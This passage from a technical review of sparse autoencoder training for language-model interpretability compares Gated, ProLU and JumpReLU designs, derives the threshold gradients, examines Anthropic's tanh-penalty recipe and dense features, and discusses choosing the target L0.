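In the main comparison, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary L1 SAEs 50% more features to make up for the extra computation Gated SAEs need in training. The Gated SAEs still had the better trade-off at every site tested in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, and at many sites they recovered the same loss with half as many active features. Their reconstructions also showed almost no shrinkage.

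Correcting the magnitudes explains only a small part of this gain. The team froze the encoder and decoder directions of an L1 SAE and trained a new scale and shift for each feature's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap to the Gated SAE, so the Gated SAE must also have learned better directions. In Bal's toy model, by contrast, wrong magnitudes caused most of the L1 error.

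The evidence on interpretability is weaker. Raters who did not know which design each feature came from scored 342 features from the two larger models as 0, 1 or 2. Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that gated features were at least comparable in interpretability. They also conceded that pruning an L1 SAE's many weak activations after training might close part of the gap in L0.

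Gated SAEs can have many dead features. In *Jumping Ahead*, about 40% were dead at one layer of Gemma 2 9B with the original loss, even though the team periodically reinitialized them. Wieciech and colleagues found 63% dead in an ordinary Gated SAE on the residual stream of Pythia-1B, at a mean L0 of about 125.

### From a gate to a threshold

Because the two paths share an encoder row, a Gated SAE is really an ordinary encoder with a threshold. The gate is open when $w_i\cdot(x-b_{dec}) > -b_i^{gate}$. Multiplying both sides by $e^{r_i}$ and adding $b_i^{mag}$ turns this into

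$$\pi_i^{mag} > \theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = b_i^{mag} - e^{r_i}\,b_i^{gate}$$

A single pre-activation and a threshold can therefore replace the gate and its side task, if there is some way to train the threshold.

Taggart (2024) tried this at about the same time in *ProLU*. His activation function leaves a feature's encoder output unchanged above a learned threshold and sets it to zero below. He trained the threshold with artificial derivatives and kept an L1 penalty. On layer 6 of GPT-2, this gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than ReLU SAEs with an L1 or a square-root penalty.

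Taggart was unsure why it worked. His made-up gradients were not the true gradients of his loss, and he suspected that they happened to point more towards a low L0, his actual goal. He also recalled that applying the made-up derivative only to the threshold performed significantly worse than applying it to the encoder output as well. Gao and colleagues later found that ProLU SAEs reconstructed less well than Gated SAEs or SAEs that keep only the largest activations (TopK SAEs).

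### JumpReLU and its exact penalty

The JumpReLU SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues uses the same kind of threshold but penalizes the count itself:

$$f_i = \pi_i\,H(\pi_i-\theta_i), \qquad L = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i H(\pi_i-\theta_i)$$

A threshold helps because a feature's pre-activation is often slightly positive even when its concept is absent. Suppose it reaches 0.3 when the concept is absent and is 1 when the concept is present. A ReLU SAE can remove the false activations by lowering the encoder bias by 0.3, but this also lowers the true activation to 0.7. A threshold of 0.3 removes the false activations and leaves the true one at 1.

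The encoder and decoder still get an ordinary gradient from the reconstruction error on tokens where a feature is on. They get none from the penalty, which acts only on the thresholds. This prevents shrinkage, because no term in the loss penalizes the size of an active feature's activation. But the threshold appears only inside step functions, so the loss on any single token has zero gradient with respect to it.

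### Flat on one token, sloped on average

The loss averaged over all tokens does have a slope. To derive it, hold everything fixed except one feature's threshold $\theta$. Let $p(z)$ be the probability density of that feature's pre-activation. Let $E_{off}(z)$ be the average squared error on tokens with pre-activation $z$ if the feature is off, and $E_{on}(z)$ the average if it is on. Leaving out the penalty on the other features, the average loss is

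$$\bar{L}(\theta) = \int_{-\infty}^{\theta} E_{off}(z)\,p(z)\,dz + \int_{\theta}^{\infty}\big(E_{on}(z)+\lambda\big)\,p(z)\,dz$$

The threshold appears only as a limit of the two integrals. Raising it slightly moves a thin slice of tokens from the second integral to the first, so

$$\frac{d\bar{L}}{d\theta} = \big(E_{off}(\theta)-E_{on}(\theta)-\lambda\big)\,p(\theta)$$

This is the slope $(R-\lambda)\,p$ that explained why a gate without a reconstruction gradient collapses. $R$ is how much the feature reduces the error on tokens exactly at the threshold.

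To calculate $R$, let $u$ be the part of the activation that the decoder bias and the other features leave unexplained. The squared error is $\|u\|^2$ with the feature off and $\|u-\theta d\|^2$ with it on, where $d$ is its decoder column. The difference is

$$2\theta\,d\cdot u - \theta^2\|d\|^2 = 2\theta\,d\cdot\big(u-\tfrac{1}{2}\theta d\big)$$

Rajamanoharan and colleagues write this as $I = 2\theta\,d\cdot(x-\hat{x})$, with the convention that a feature exactly at its threshold is half on. The slope is then

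$$\frac{d\bar{L}}{d\theta} = \big(E[\,I \mid \pi=\theta\,]-\lambda\big)\,p(\theta)$$

In the one-feature example, the pre-activation equals the true strength, so $u = \theta d$ at the threshold and $R = \theta^2$. The slope is zero at the exact L0 cutoff, $\theta = \sqrt{\lambda}$, which is 0.447 for $\lambda = 0.2$.

### Estimating the slope from a batch

The true derivative of a step is an infinitely tall, infinitely narrow spike at the threshold, which a finite batch of tokens almost never hits. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace the spike with a kernel $K$, a bump centred on zero with an area of 1, and stretch it to a bandwidth $\varepsilon$. In the backward pass, they use these two pseudo-derivatives:

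$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) := -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}H(z-\theta) := -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Their kernel is a rectangle, equal to 1 between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ and 0 elsewhere. A token therefore affects a feature's threshold only if the pre-activation is within $\varepsilon/2$ of that threshold.

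Backpropagation multiplies the first pseudo-derivative by the slope of the squared error with respect to the activation, $-2\,d\cdot(x-\hat{x})$, which gives $(I/\varepsilon)K$. The penalty contributes $-(\lambda/\varepsilon)K$. Averaged over a batch of $N$ tokens, the gradient for the threshold is

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(I_n-\lambda)\,K\!\left(\frac{\pi_n-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

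This is a kernel density estimate, a standard way to estimate a density at a point. With a rectangular kernel, the estimate is the number of samples in a window around the point, divided by the total number of samples and the window's width. Here each sample is also weighted by $I_n-\lambda$, so the result estimates the slope of the average loss, which is the density at the threshold times the average of $I-\lambda$ there.

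The window must cover both sides of the threshold. For a unit-length decoder column, a token just below the threshold gives $I = 2\theta\,d\cdot u$, because the reconstruction leaves the feature out. A token just above gives $2\theta\,d\cdot u - 2\theta^2$, because the reconstruction includes it. The correct value, $2\theta\,d\cdot u - \theta^2$, is the average of the two.

Taggart had looked for this kind of justification for his own gradients. Unlike his, JumpReLU's made-up derivatives estimate the gradient of a loss that contains L0 itself, so no separate argument is needed for why they should lower L0.

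### Choosing the bandwidth

The estimate is noisy if the window is narrow, because few tokens fall inside it, and biased if the window is wide, because it averages over tokens that are not at the threshold. To see how large these errors are, suppose a feature's pre-activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, its threshold is 0.06, and each batch has 4,096 tokens.

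| Bandwidth $\varepsilon$ | Tokens in the window per batch | Random error of the density in one batch | Bias of the density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 105% | 0.1% |
| 0.005 | 4.6 | 46% | 2% |
| 0.02 | 24.5 | 20% | 35% |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a bandwidth of 0.001, after scaling the activations to a mean squared norm of 1. At that bandwidth, a single batch gives very little information about this feature's threshold, but training on 8 billion tokens takes nearly two million batches, and the random errors in their gradient estimates largely cancel.

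A biased density estimate alone would not move the final threshold, because the density multiplies both $R$ and $\lambda$, so the slope is still zero at the same point. The harmful bias is in $R$, because a wide window includes tokens on which the feature is more or less useful than it is at the threshold.

In *Gemma Scope*, a large public release of JumpReLU SAEs, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found that if the bandwidth is too large, the SAEs are sparse but reconstruct less well than they could, and if it is too small, the thresholds fail to train and the SAEs do not become sparse.

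The shape of the kernel matters less. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, with 2 billion training tokens, Rajamanoharan and colleagues got similar results with rectangular, triangular, Gaussian and Epanechnikov (parabolic) kernels.

Two implementation details keep the estimate valid. The trainable parameter is $\ln\theta$, so the threshold stays positive. The code also applies a ReLU to the pre-activations first, because the window around a very small threshold could otherwise include negative pre-activations, which should not affect the estimate.

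### The same threshold gradient as a sigmoid

A sigmoid penalty $\lambda\,\sigma((\pi-\theta)/T)$ has the following slope with respect to the threshold:

$$-\frac{\lambda}{T}\,\sigma'\!\left(\frac{\pi-\theta}{T}\right), \qquad \sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))$$

The function $\sigma'$ is the density of the logistic distribution centred on zero, so it is a valid kernel. Setting $K = \sigma'$ and $\varepsilon = T$ in the pseudo-derivative of the step gives the same expression as differentiating the sigmoid penalty with respect to the threshold. Training the threshold with a sigmoid penalty is therefore equivalent to training it with an exact count and a logistic straight-through estimator.

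They differ in the values that the forward pass computes and in the parameters that receive a gradient:

| | Sigmoid in the penalty and the code | Exact gate with a logistic STE |
|---|---|---|
| Count in the loss | Sum of gates, including leakage | L0 |
| Code for the decoder | Small values for inactive features | Exact zeros for inactive features |
| Penalty gradient for the threshold | $-\lambda\sigma'/T$ | $-\lambda\sigma'/T$ |
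| Penalty gradient for the pre-activation | $+\lambda\sigma'/T$ | None |

The forward value of the count affects training only if the loss depends on the count nonlinearly, because the gradient of a linear penalty depends only on its slope. In the example with 131,072 features, 70 features were on but the soft gates added up to 947. If the loss penalized the squared distance from a target of 70, the exact count would produce no gradient, while the soft count would push the number of active features down as if 877 too many were on.

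The exact forward value matters even more in the code. Because the decoder never receives leakage, it can't learn to rely on it, and training needs no later switch to hard gates that could damage the reconstruction. Widening the STE's window makes the threshold's gradient less accurate but leaves the code exact, whereas raising a soft gate's temperature increases its leakage.

The pre-activation's gradient is a design choice. A true sigmoid penalty pushes the encoder to lower pre-activations near the threshold, and JumpReLU's designers could have added a pseudo-derivative that does the same. In a reply under *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of them wrote, without giving figures, that training the other parameters this way worked less well than training only the threshold this way. Taggart, also without figures, reported the opposite for ProLU, which used an L1 penalty and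 a different STE.

The equivalence is only approximate for the reconstruction error. Differentiating a soft gate in the code multiplies the kernel by the magnitude $\pi$ instead of $\theta$, and the error $x-\hat{x}$ includes the leaks. These differences are small near the threshold, but the logistic kernel has long tails, so values farther from the threshold also contribute to the gradient.

The logistic kernel's tails would also bring back a problem with the soft gate, which puts pressure on rare features even from tokens where their pre-activations are far below threshold. The rectangular kernel ignores those tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues do not list the logistic kernel among those they compared, so it is unclear how much this would matter.

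A rectangle of width $\varepsilon$ has the same standard deviation as a logistic kernel with temperature $\varepsilon/(2\pi) \approx 0.16\varepsilon$, so the usual bandwidth of 0.001 corresponds to a sigmoid with a temperature of about 0.00016. Using a sigmoid that steep as the gate in the forward pass would cause little leakage below the threshold, but just as few pre-activations would receive a significant gradient as with JumpReLU.

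### How JumpReLU SAEs compare

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, each with 131,000 features and 8 billion training tokens. In each of three layers, they trained SAEs on the attention output, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) output and the residual stream. At equal L0, the JumpReLU SAEs consistently damaged the language model's predictions less than the Gated SAEs did. They did at least as well as the TopK SAEs, and often slightly better.

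JumpReLU and Gated SAEs can compute the same functions, so JumpReLU's advantage must come from the loss and its gradients. In a reply under the early-access post, the developer reported that replacing L0 with L1 in a JumpReLU SAE worsened its trade-offs, leaving them not significantly better than those of Gated SAEs. This suggests that the advantage comes from the L0 penalty.

JumpReLU SAEs are also more efficient to train than Gated or TopK SAEs, because they need neither the second decoder pass of a Gated SAE nor the partial sorting of a TopK SAE. Few of their features were dead, even without reinitialization or an extra loss term.

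Five raters judged 405 features from 81 of these SAEs without knowing which design each came from, and found the three designs similarly interpretable. In an automated test, the language model Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each feature from examples, then used it to predict the feature's activations. Across 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs, the predictions correlated slightly better with the true activations for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs. The correlations varied far more within each design than between designs, and were clearly above zero even for an untrained SAE with random weights.

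The study covers only one language model, though the team mentions similar preliminary results on the Pythia models. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also point out that the exact step causes trouble for integrated gradients, a method used in some later analyses to estimate a feature's effect by adding up gradients along a path, because the sum can miss the change at the jump.

The method adds two settings, the bandwidth and the initial threshold, and the team set both to 0.001. With a threshold this low, nearly half of all features are active on each token at the start if the pre-activations are symmetric around zero. The thresholds must then increase substantially, and the sparsity coefficient rises gradually over the first 40 million tokens.

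### Aiming for a chosen L0

With the ordinary penalty, the final L0 depends on $\lambda$ in a way that one can find out only by training. The same pseudo-derivatives also work for other functions of the count, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues used them to train towards a target $L_0^*$:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|f\|_0}{L_0^*}-1\right)^2$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the SAEs trained on one layer of Gemma 2 9B ended close to their targets, with about the same trade-off as under the linear penalty. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses a penalty of this kind for SAEs trained on medical text, with targets from 20 to about 650.

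As written, the formula applies to each token separately, so it also penalizes variation between tokens in the number of active features. Suppose the target is 50, and half the tokens have 25 active features and the other half 75. The mean is on target, but every token has a penalty of $0.25\lambda$, and activating more features on the tokens with 25 would lower it. This pulls the SAE towards a fixed number of active features per token. Lieberum and colleagues gave the freedom to vary that number as a reason for preferring JumpReLU to TopK.

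### What dense features represent

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more features that are active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, though these dense features are a tiny share of the total. JumpReLU SAEs have no more of them than TopK SAEs. With a cutoff of 1% of tokens instead, Gated SAEs have about as many as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more when L0 is high.

An exact L0 penalty counts activations regardless of how they are spread across features, so one feature that is on for half of all tokens adds as much as 500 features that are each on for one token in 1,000. A dense feature survives if it reduces squared error by more than $\lambda$ on the tokens near its threshold. An L1 penalty is larger for stronger activations, and the developer who discussed the change to L1 guessed that it would remove the dense features, but the team had not checked. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also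 suspected that JumpReLU might lose its advantage over Gated SAEs if these features were removed.

Whether dense features should be removed depends on what they represent. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tests whether training creates them. The researchers trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions spanned by its dense features from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared again. The language model's activations therefore contain a part that is in use on most tokens, and SAEs with sparse codes need dense features to reconstruct it.

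Most of the densest features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE feature can't have a negative activation, so a direction along which the activations vary both ways takes two features, one for each sign. If the model uses that direction on nearly every token, one of the two is nearly always on. Wieciech and colleagues use signed features, which can represent such a direction with one unit. In a blinded check, however, the two sides of a signed feature rarely had opposite meanings that a person could name.

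Some dense features have identifiable roles. In Gemma 2 2B, several track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the text. Another group, about 40% of the dense features at layer 25, lies in directions that hardly affect which token the model predicts next. Removing one such direction changed how spread out the model's predictions were. This effect was much smaller when the researchers froze the model's final rescaling step, which suggests the direction helps regulate the model's confidence.

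A third group of features seems to change meaning with the text. The researchers pushed the model along these directions while it wrote, and another language model judged which of a pair's two features the result resembled. The judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when given examples of the features from the same text, and 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. Such a feature may mark whichever topic is active, so someone looking for one fixed meaning across many texts would find none.

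This evidence is stronger for the subspace that the dense features span than for the individual features. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop abstract, reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points find the same dense subspace but divide it into different features. So a dense feature can be part of something real in the model even though its exact direction depends on the random starting point.

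### What later SAEs use

Lieberum and colleagues used the linear L0 penalty and the bandwidth of 0.001 throughout *Gemma Scope*, which contains over 2,000 SAEs, counting the different sparsity levels. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, kept the JumpReLU, the rectangular-window settings and the bandwidth for SAEs on the newer Gemma 3 models, but changed the penalty to

$$\frac{2\lambda}{L_0^*}\big(\|f\|_0-L_0^*\big)^2$$

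They chose the factor in front so that the gradient would roughly match the linear penalty's when twice the target number of features is active. Differentiating gives $4\lambda$ at that point, compared with $\lambda$ for the linear penalty. They also raised the coefficient over 50,000 steps instead of 10,000.

A second penalty targets dense features directly. A feature's frequency is its average gate value over a batch, so the STE gives it a gradient too. With an aggressive version of this penalty, no feature was active on more than 10% of tokens. There is some reason to discourage frequent features, since McDougall and colleagues found them slightly less interpretable in an automated test.

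A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, an earlier research note on the idea, objected that frequent features may be the natural axes of a dense subspace. Splitting them into rarer ones could raise interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from the features the model uses. The retraining experiment strengthens this objection. If the dense subspace is part of the model, a frequency penalty can't remove it, so the SAE must either spread it over rarer features or leave it in the reconstruction error. The evaluation of *Gemma Scope 2* does not show which happens.

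*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses JumpReLU with an L0 penalty as the main design for a suite of SAEs on Qwen3, citing its performance in *Gemma Scope*. One practitioner reports in *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* that L0 barely falls during the first billion tokens of training, which may make the method harder for smaller projects to use.

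## Why does a tanh penalty work better with a learned threshold?

JumpReLU SAEs do not need an exact L0 penalty. In January 2025, Anthropic published a training recipe that pairs the learned threshold with a tanh penalty, which it had set aside in February 2024 because it produced dense features. Anthropic published no experiment that tests whether the threshold solved the density problem, though that is the obvious explanation. It wrote that it had not extensively ablated its choices, and its note includes no feature densities and no comparison with tanh on an ordinary ReLU SAE.

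In the meantime, Anthropic had also become less concerned about dense features. Later in 2024, it compared L1, Gated and TopK SAEs. A TopK SAE with an L0 of 50 had 261 features active on more than 1% of tokens, while an L1 SAE with an L0 of 38 had 13. Researchers scored 100 features without knowing which SAE each came from and saw no clear difference in quality. They concluded that dense features did not seem harmful in SAEs with many features and a low L0, and that the tanh penalty might have been less flawed than they had thought. At an L0 of 100, however, dozens of TopK features were active on more than 10% of tokens, and most of these made little sense. Anthropic's reduced concern about dense features may be part of why tanh returned, whether or not the new SAEs had fewer of them.

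### The recipe term by term

Anthropic uses the recipe for SAEs and for crosscoders, which read and reconstruct several layers of a model at once. For an SAE with JumpReLU activations $f_i$, the loss is

$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda_S\sum_i \tanh\big(4 f_i\|d_i\|\big) + \lambda_P\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i-\pi_i)\,\|d_i\|$$

The coefficient $\lambda_S$ rises linearly from zero over the entire run to a final value between about 10 and 20, and $\lambda_P$ is $3\times10^{-6}$. Most parts of the recipe block one of the known degenerate solutions:

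| Part | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hard threshold | Leakage, and small gates with large magnitudes | Dense features |
| Tanh | Splitting, and most shrinkage | Strong activations feel almost no pressure |
| Column length inside tanh | Lowering the penalty by rescaling | The bandwidth still depends on the scale |
| Loss on inactive features | Features that can never recover | Revived features may be useless |
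| Slowly rising $\lambda_S$ | Collapse before features find a direction | The final L0 is unknown in advance |

Anthropic scales the activations to an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is their number of dimensions. On that scale, the tanh term is almost a count of active features. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so their average length would be 48, and 70 perpendicular features of equal strength would each contribute about 5.7. The tanh term reaches 0.5 at a contribution of 0.14 and 0.999 at a contribution of 1.

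The 2024 penalty is therefore still almost flat for strong activations, so gradient descent can leave a feature on even where switching it off would lower the loss. A learned threshold near 0.1 does not help on a token where the feature's activation is 2, because the threshold's gradient window ends at 1.1. The loss does not guarantee that a dense feature with strong activations becomes rarer.

A clearer difference from the original JumpReLU method is that Anthropic lets the sparsity gradient reach all parameters, whereas Rajamanoharan and colleagues' L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. The tanh term has a nonzero gradient with respect to the activation itself, so it trains the encoder to shrink weak activations, much as L1 does. L0 can therefore fall before the thresholds have moved far.

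This matters because thresholds change slowly. Original-style training starts them at 0.001 and adjusts their logarithms with a learning rate of 0.00007. Adam usually moves a parameter by at most about one learning rate per step, so raising a threshold to 0.06 takes at least 58,000 steps. At 4,096 tokens per step, that is about 240 million tokens, even if every step raises the threshold.

The threshold's gradient is also less accurate with a tanh penalty than with a direct L0 count. The straight-through estimator multiplies the threshold by the slope of the loss at the current activation. Just below the threshold, the activation is zero and the tanh term has its full slope of 4 (for a unit-length column). Just above it, the slope is lower. At a threshold of 0.1, averaging over both sides gives an estimate of 0.37, close to the true jump in the penalty, $\tanh(0.4) = 0.38$. At a threshold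 of 1, the estimate is 2.0, twice the true jump, so the penalty pushes high thresholds up about twice as hard as it should.

### The loss on features that do not fire

The last term, which Anthropic calls the pre-act loss, applies only when a feature is below its threshold. Its gradient raises the pre-activation by the same amount however far below the threshold it is. The term therefore pushes a dead feature slightly back towards activating, whereas a sigmoid penalty would push it further below the threshold.

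Anthropic found the pre-act loss extremely helpful against dead features. Its coefficient must be small because the loss acts on nearly every token. If a feature fires once in 1,000 tokens, the loss pushes its pre-activation up on the other 999. A tiny coefficient can still be enough to revive a dead feature, because Adam divides each step by the typical size of the gradient. If a feature's bias gets gradient only from the pre-act loss, the bias can rise at close to the full learning rate. Once the feature fires, the much larger reconstruction and sparsity gradients outweigh the gradient from the pre-act loss.

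The formula printed in Anthropic's note uses the activation $f_i$ in this term, whereas later implementations use the pre-activation $\pi_i$, as in the formula above. A dead feature's activation is zero on every token, so the printed version would lower its threshold without steadily raising its pre-activation.

The initialization also protects features. Anthropic sets the encoder biases so that about 10,000 features initially fire on each input, with all features firing about equally often. In an SAE with 131,072 features, each one would initially fire on about 7.6% of tokens and have many chances to learn a useful direction before $\lambda_S$ becomes large.

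### Comparing the bandwidths

Anthropic's bandwidth of 2 can't be compared directly with the original 0.001 because the activations are scaled differently. Rajamanoharan and colleagues scale them to a mean squared length of 1, so dividing Anthropic's values by $\sqrt{n}$ puts both on roughly the same scale.

| Gemma 2 2B, activations of length 1 | Original JumpReLU | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | 0.001 | 0.042 |
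| Initial threshold | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Bandwidth relative to initial threshold | 1 | 20 |

Anthropic's window is about 42 times as wide. Anthropic's decoder columns start at a length of about 0.58 instead of 1, so the initial ratio is closer to 24 when measured by a feature's contribution to the reconstruction. The ratio can change during training because the columns are free to grow or shrink. If a feature's activations and threshold shrink tenfold while its column grows tenfold, the loss stays the same, but the fixed window becomes ten times as wide relative to the activations.

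In the earlier example, a feature's pre-activations have a standard deviation of 0.02 and its threshold is 0.06. With the original bandwidth, about one token in a batch of 4,096 falls inside the window. With Anthropic's bandwidth, about 103 do, so the threshold receives a much steadier gradient signal. That signal is badly biased, however, because the estimated density is about 2.7 times the true density at the threshold. When the threshold is low, Anthropic's window also extends below zero and includes negative pre-activations, which the original method excludes.

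### Does the recipe train more easily?

The open-source training library SAELens supports both the tanh penalty and the original one. Its guide, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, describes the tanh version as a bit easier to train. It recommends using at least two billion tokens with the original penalty, and widening the bandwidth if L0 doesn't fall.

In the practitioner's report mentioned earlier, David Chanin found that L0 barely responded for the first billion tokens or more of original-style training, and he never got that method to work on a toy model. With Anthropic's recipe, changing the coefficient changed L0 without such long runs, and it also worked on toy models. This is one practitioner's account, without a side-by-side comparison of the two methods. Chanin is also one of the library's developers, so the library's advice is not independent confirmation.

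The switch changed the penalty, the gradient path, the bandwidth and the treatment of inactive features at once. The bandwidth alone might explain part of the difference. SAELens's example for the original penalty uses a bandwidth of 0.01 on 1,024-dimensional activations scaled as in Anthropic's recipe. On the scale that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used, that is about 0.0003, a third of their value. It is unclear whether Chanin's slow runs used such a narrow bandwidth.

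Original-style training does not always need billions of tokens. *Resurrecting the Salmon* trained its medical SAEs on 49 million tokens, with the original bandwidth and scale but a quadratic L0 penalty. It compares its SAEs with *Gemma Scope* over a range of L0s, which suggests that L0 fell. However, a narrow dataset may be easier to fit, and the quadratic penalty has a much larger gradient than a linear one when L0 is far above its target.

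In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with Anthropic's recipe and found that the sparser ones had lower thresholds and lower encoder biases. A feature fires when its encoder row's response to the input exceeds the threshold minus the bias, so the biases must have fallen by more than the thresholds, unless the encoder rows also changed. This fits the idea that the tanh penalty works largely through the encoder. If so, the learned threshold contributes less to the overall sparsity than the name JumpReLU suggests, although it can still adjust the cutoff of individual features.

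Other researchers have adopted the recipe for transcoders, which read the input of an MLP layer and reconstruct its output. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept the tanh scale of 4 and the bandwidth of 2, raised $\lambda_S$ linearly to 10 and trained on 400 million tokens. They used a pre-act coefficient of $3\times10^{-5}$, ten times Anthropic's value. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) applies the tanh penalty to cross-layer transcoders for vision models, in which a feature can write to the outputs of all later layers. Its pre-act loss is the sum of $-\pi_i$ over all features, so it raises active features as well as inactive ones. Both papers show that the recipe carries over to other architectures, but neither measures what tanh adds.

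*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) comes closest to a partial ablation. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B with JumpReLU and Anthropic's pre-act loss, but replaced tanh with the quadratic L0 penalty from *Gemma Scope 2*. In this JumpReLU version, 41.2% of the features were dead, compared with about 3% in the TopK versions, which used a different loss to revive dead features. The JumpReLU version left 32.2% of the variance unexplained with 452 active features per token, while the best TopK version left 27.1% unexplained with 360.

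The pre-act loss was evidently not enough to keep features alive in that setup. Zhuo and colleagues found that many features died whenever L0 fell too fast, so they had to tune the coefficient over repeated runs. They attribute the high final L0 to the penalty weakening as L0 approached its target. If the target was also 360, the penalty's slope at an L0 of 452 was about $\lambda$, the same as under a linear L0 penalty, so the penalty had weakened but not disappeared. The experiment didn't include a tanh run, so it can't show whether fewer features would have died with Anthropic's penalty.

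*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) still uses the original method, training JumpReLU SAEs on vision models with an exact L0 penalty and a bandwidth of 0.001.

### When the target L0 is wrong

All these methods aim for a low L0 with good reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso asked what happens if the chosen L0 does not match the number of concepts present. They built toy data from known, perpendicular directions so they could compare each SAE feature with the true directions.

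In a simple case from the proof, concept A occurs alone on 40% of inputs, A and B occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. Both have strength 1, and the SAE may activate only one feature per input. A feature that points exactly along A reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses B in the second, for an average squared error of 0.4. A feature that combines A and B in the ratio 3 to 2 makes a small error on both groups, for an average of about 0.15. Training therefore favors the mixed feature, even though it doesn't correspond to any single concept.

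In their larger toy model, 50 concepts occur with different frequencies and correlations, and 11 are present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered them all. With an L0 of 5, every feature mixed its own concept with positive components of concepts that correlate positively with it and negative components of concepts that correlate negatively with it. With an L0 of 18, some features were mixed, but many were correct.

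Reconstruction error does not reveal the mistake. The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true directions and limited to the same L0. The correct SAE would therefore look worse on the usual plot of L0 against reconstruction.

Most of these experiments used BatchTopK, which sets the average L0 directly. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 during training learned the correct features, but those that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong ones. This is a reason to start with many active features and raise the penalty slowly, as Anthropic does, though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test that schedule.

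JumpReLU SAEs trained on the toy data with Anthropic's recipe had an L0 near the true value of 11 over much of the tested range of $\lambda_S$. This is probably because each toy concept is either absent or clearly present, so many different cutoffs select the same features. Chanin has noted that L1 SAEs settle at the true L0 even more consistently in toy models, so this behaviour is not specific to tanh or to learned thresholds.

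Nobody knows the true L0 for language models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a known concept from a few SAE features (16 in this case). They trained JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with one billion tokens each, and averaged the results over more than 100 tasks. Both designs did poorly at low L0 and best at an L0 of about 200 to 250. Above that range, JumpReLU did considerably better than BatchTopK.

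They suspect that JumpReLU copes better with a high L0 because each feature has its own threshold. A single cutoff for all features can be too low for some and too high for others. This is the best evidence that learned thresholds help in Anthropic's recipe, but it comes from a comparison with BatchTopK, not with a ReLU SAE trained with a tanh penalty. The runs also departed from the recipe by raising $\lambda_S$ over only the first 100 million tokens and keeping the learning rate constant.

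An accurate surrogate does not help if the target L0 is wrong. If a layer needs about 200 active features per token, a penalty that brings L0 to exactly 50 will still encourage mixed features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most of the open-source SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, and concluded that this is usually too low.

That advice conflicts with Anthropic's, which was to aim for greater sparsity because dense features in its TopK experiments became harder to interpret at an L0 of 100. The two studies used different models and tests, and the best L0 depends on both, as well as on the size of the SAE. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their SAE only 25 features for the 50 toy concepts, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent concepts were present on average. They look for the right L0 without labelled data by measuring how much the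 decoder columns overlap, since mixed features share components. In the toy models the overlap is smallest at the true L0, but on Gemma 2 2B it is nearly flat over a wide range, so the measure is better at detecting an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one.

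## Do random gates or direct selection avoid the problem?

A learned threshold keeps inactive features at exactly zero, but its gradient is an estimate that depends on the bandwidth. Random gates and direct selection also produce exact zeros, and neither requires an estimated gradient for the number of active features. A random gate opens with some probability, and the expected number of open gates is differentiable with respect to that probability. Direct selection fixes the number of active features in advance, so the loss needs no sparsity term.

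### How noise blocks the gate-magnitude trade

A soft gate can shrink while its magnitude grows, which lowers the penalty without harming the reconstruction. This trade is expensive for a random gate that outputs only 0 or 1. Take one feature of true strength $a$ and magnitude $m$, and let its gate be 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is

$$(1-p)\,a^2 + p\,(a-m)^2 + \lambda p$$

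Only the middle term contains $m$, so the best magnitude is $m = a$ for every positive $p$. The loss is then $a^2 + p(\lambda - a^2)$, which is linear in $p$. It is lowest at $p = 1$ if $a^2$ exceeds $\lambda$ and at $p = 0$ otherwise, so minimizing it gives exactly the L0 rule, with no shrinkage.

A soft gate with the constant value $p$ would give a squared error of $(a-pm)^2$. The random gate has the same average activation, but its error also includes the variance:

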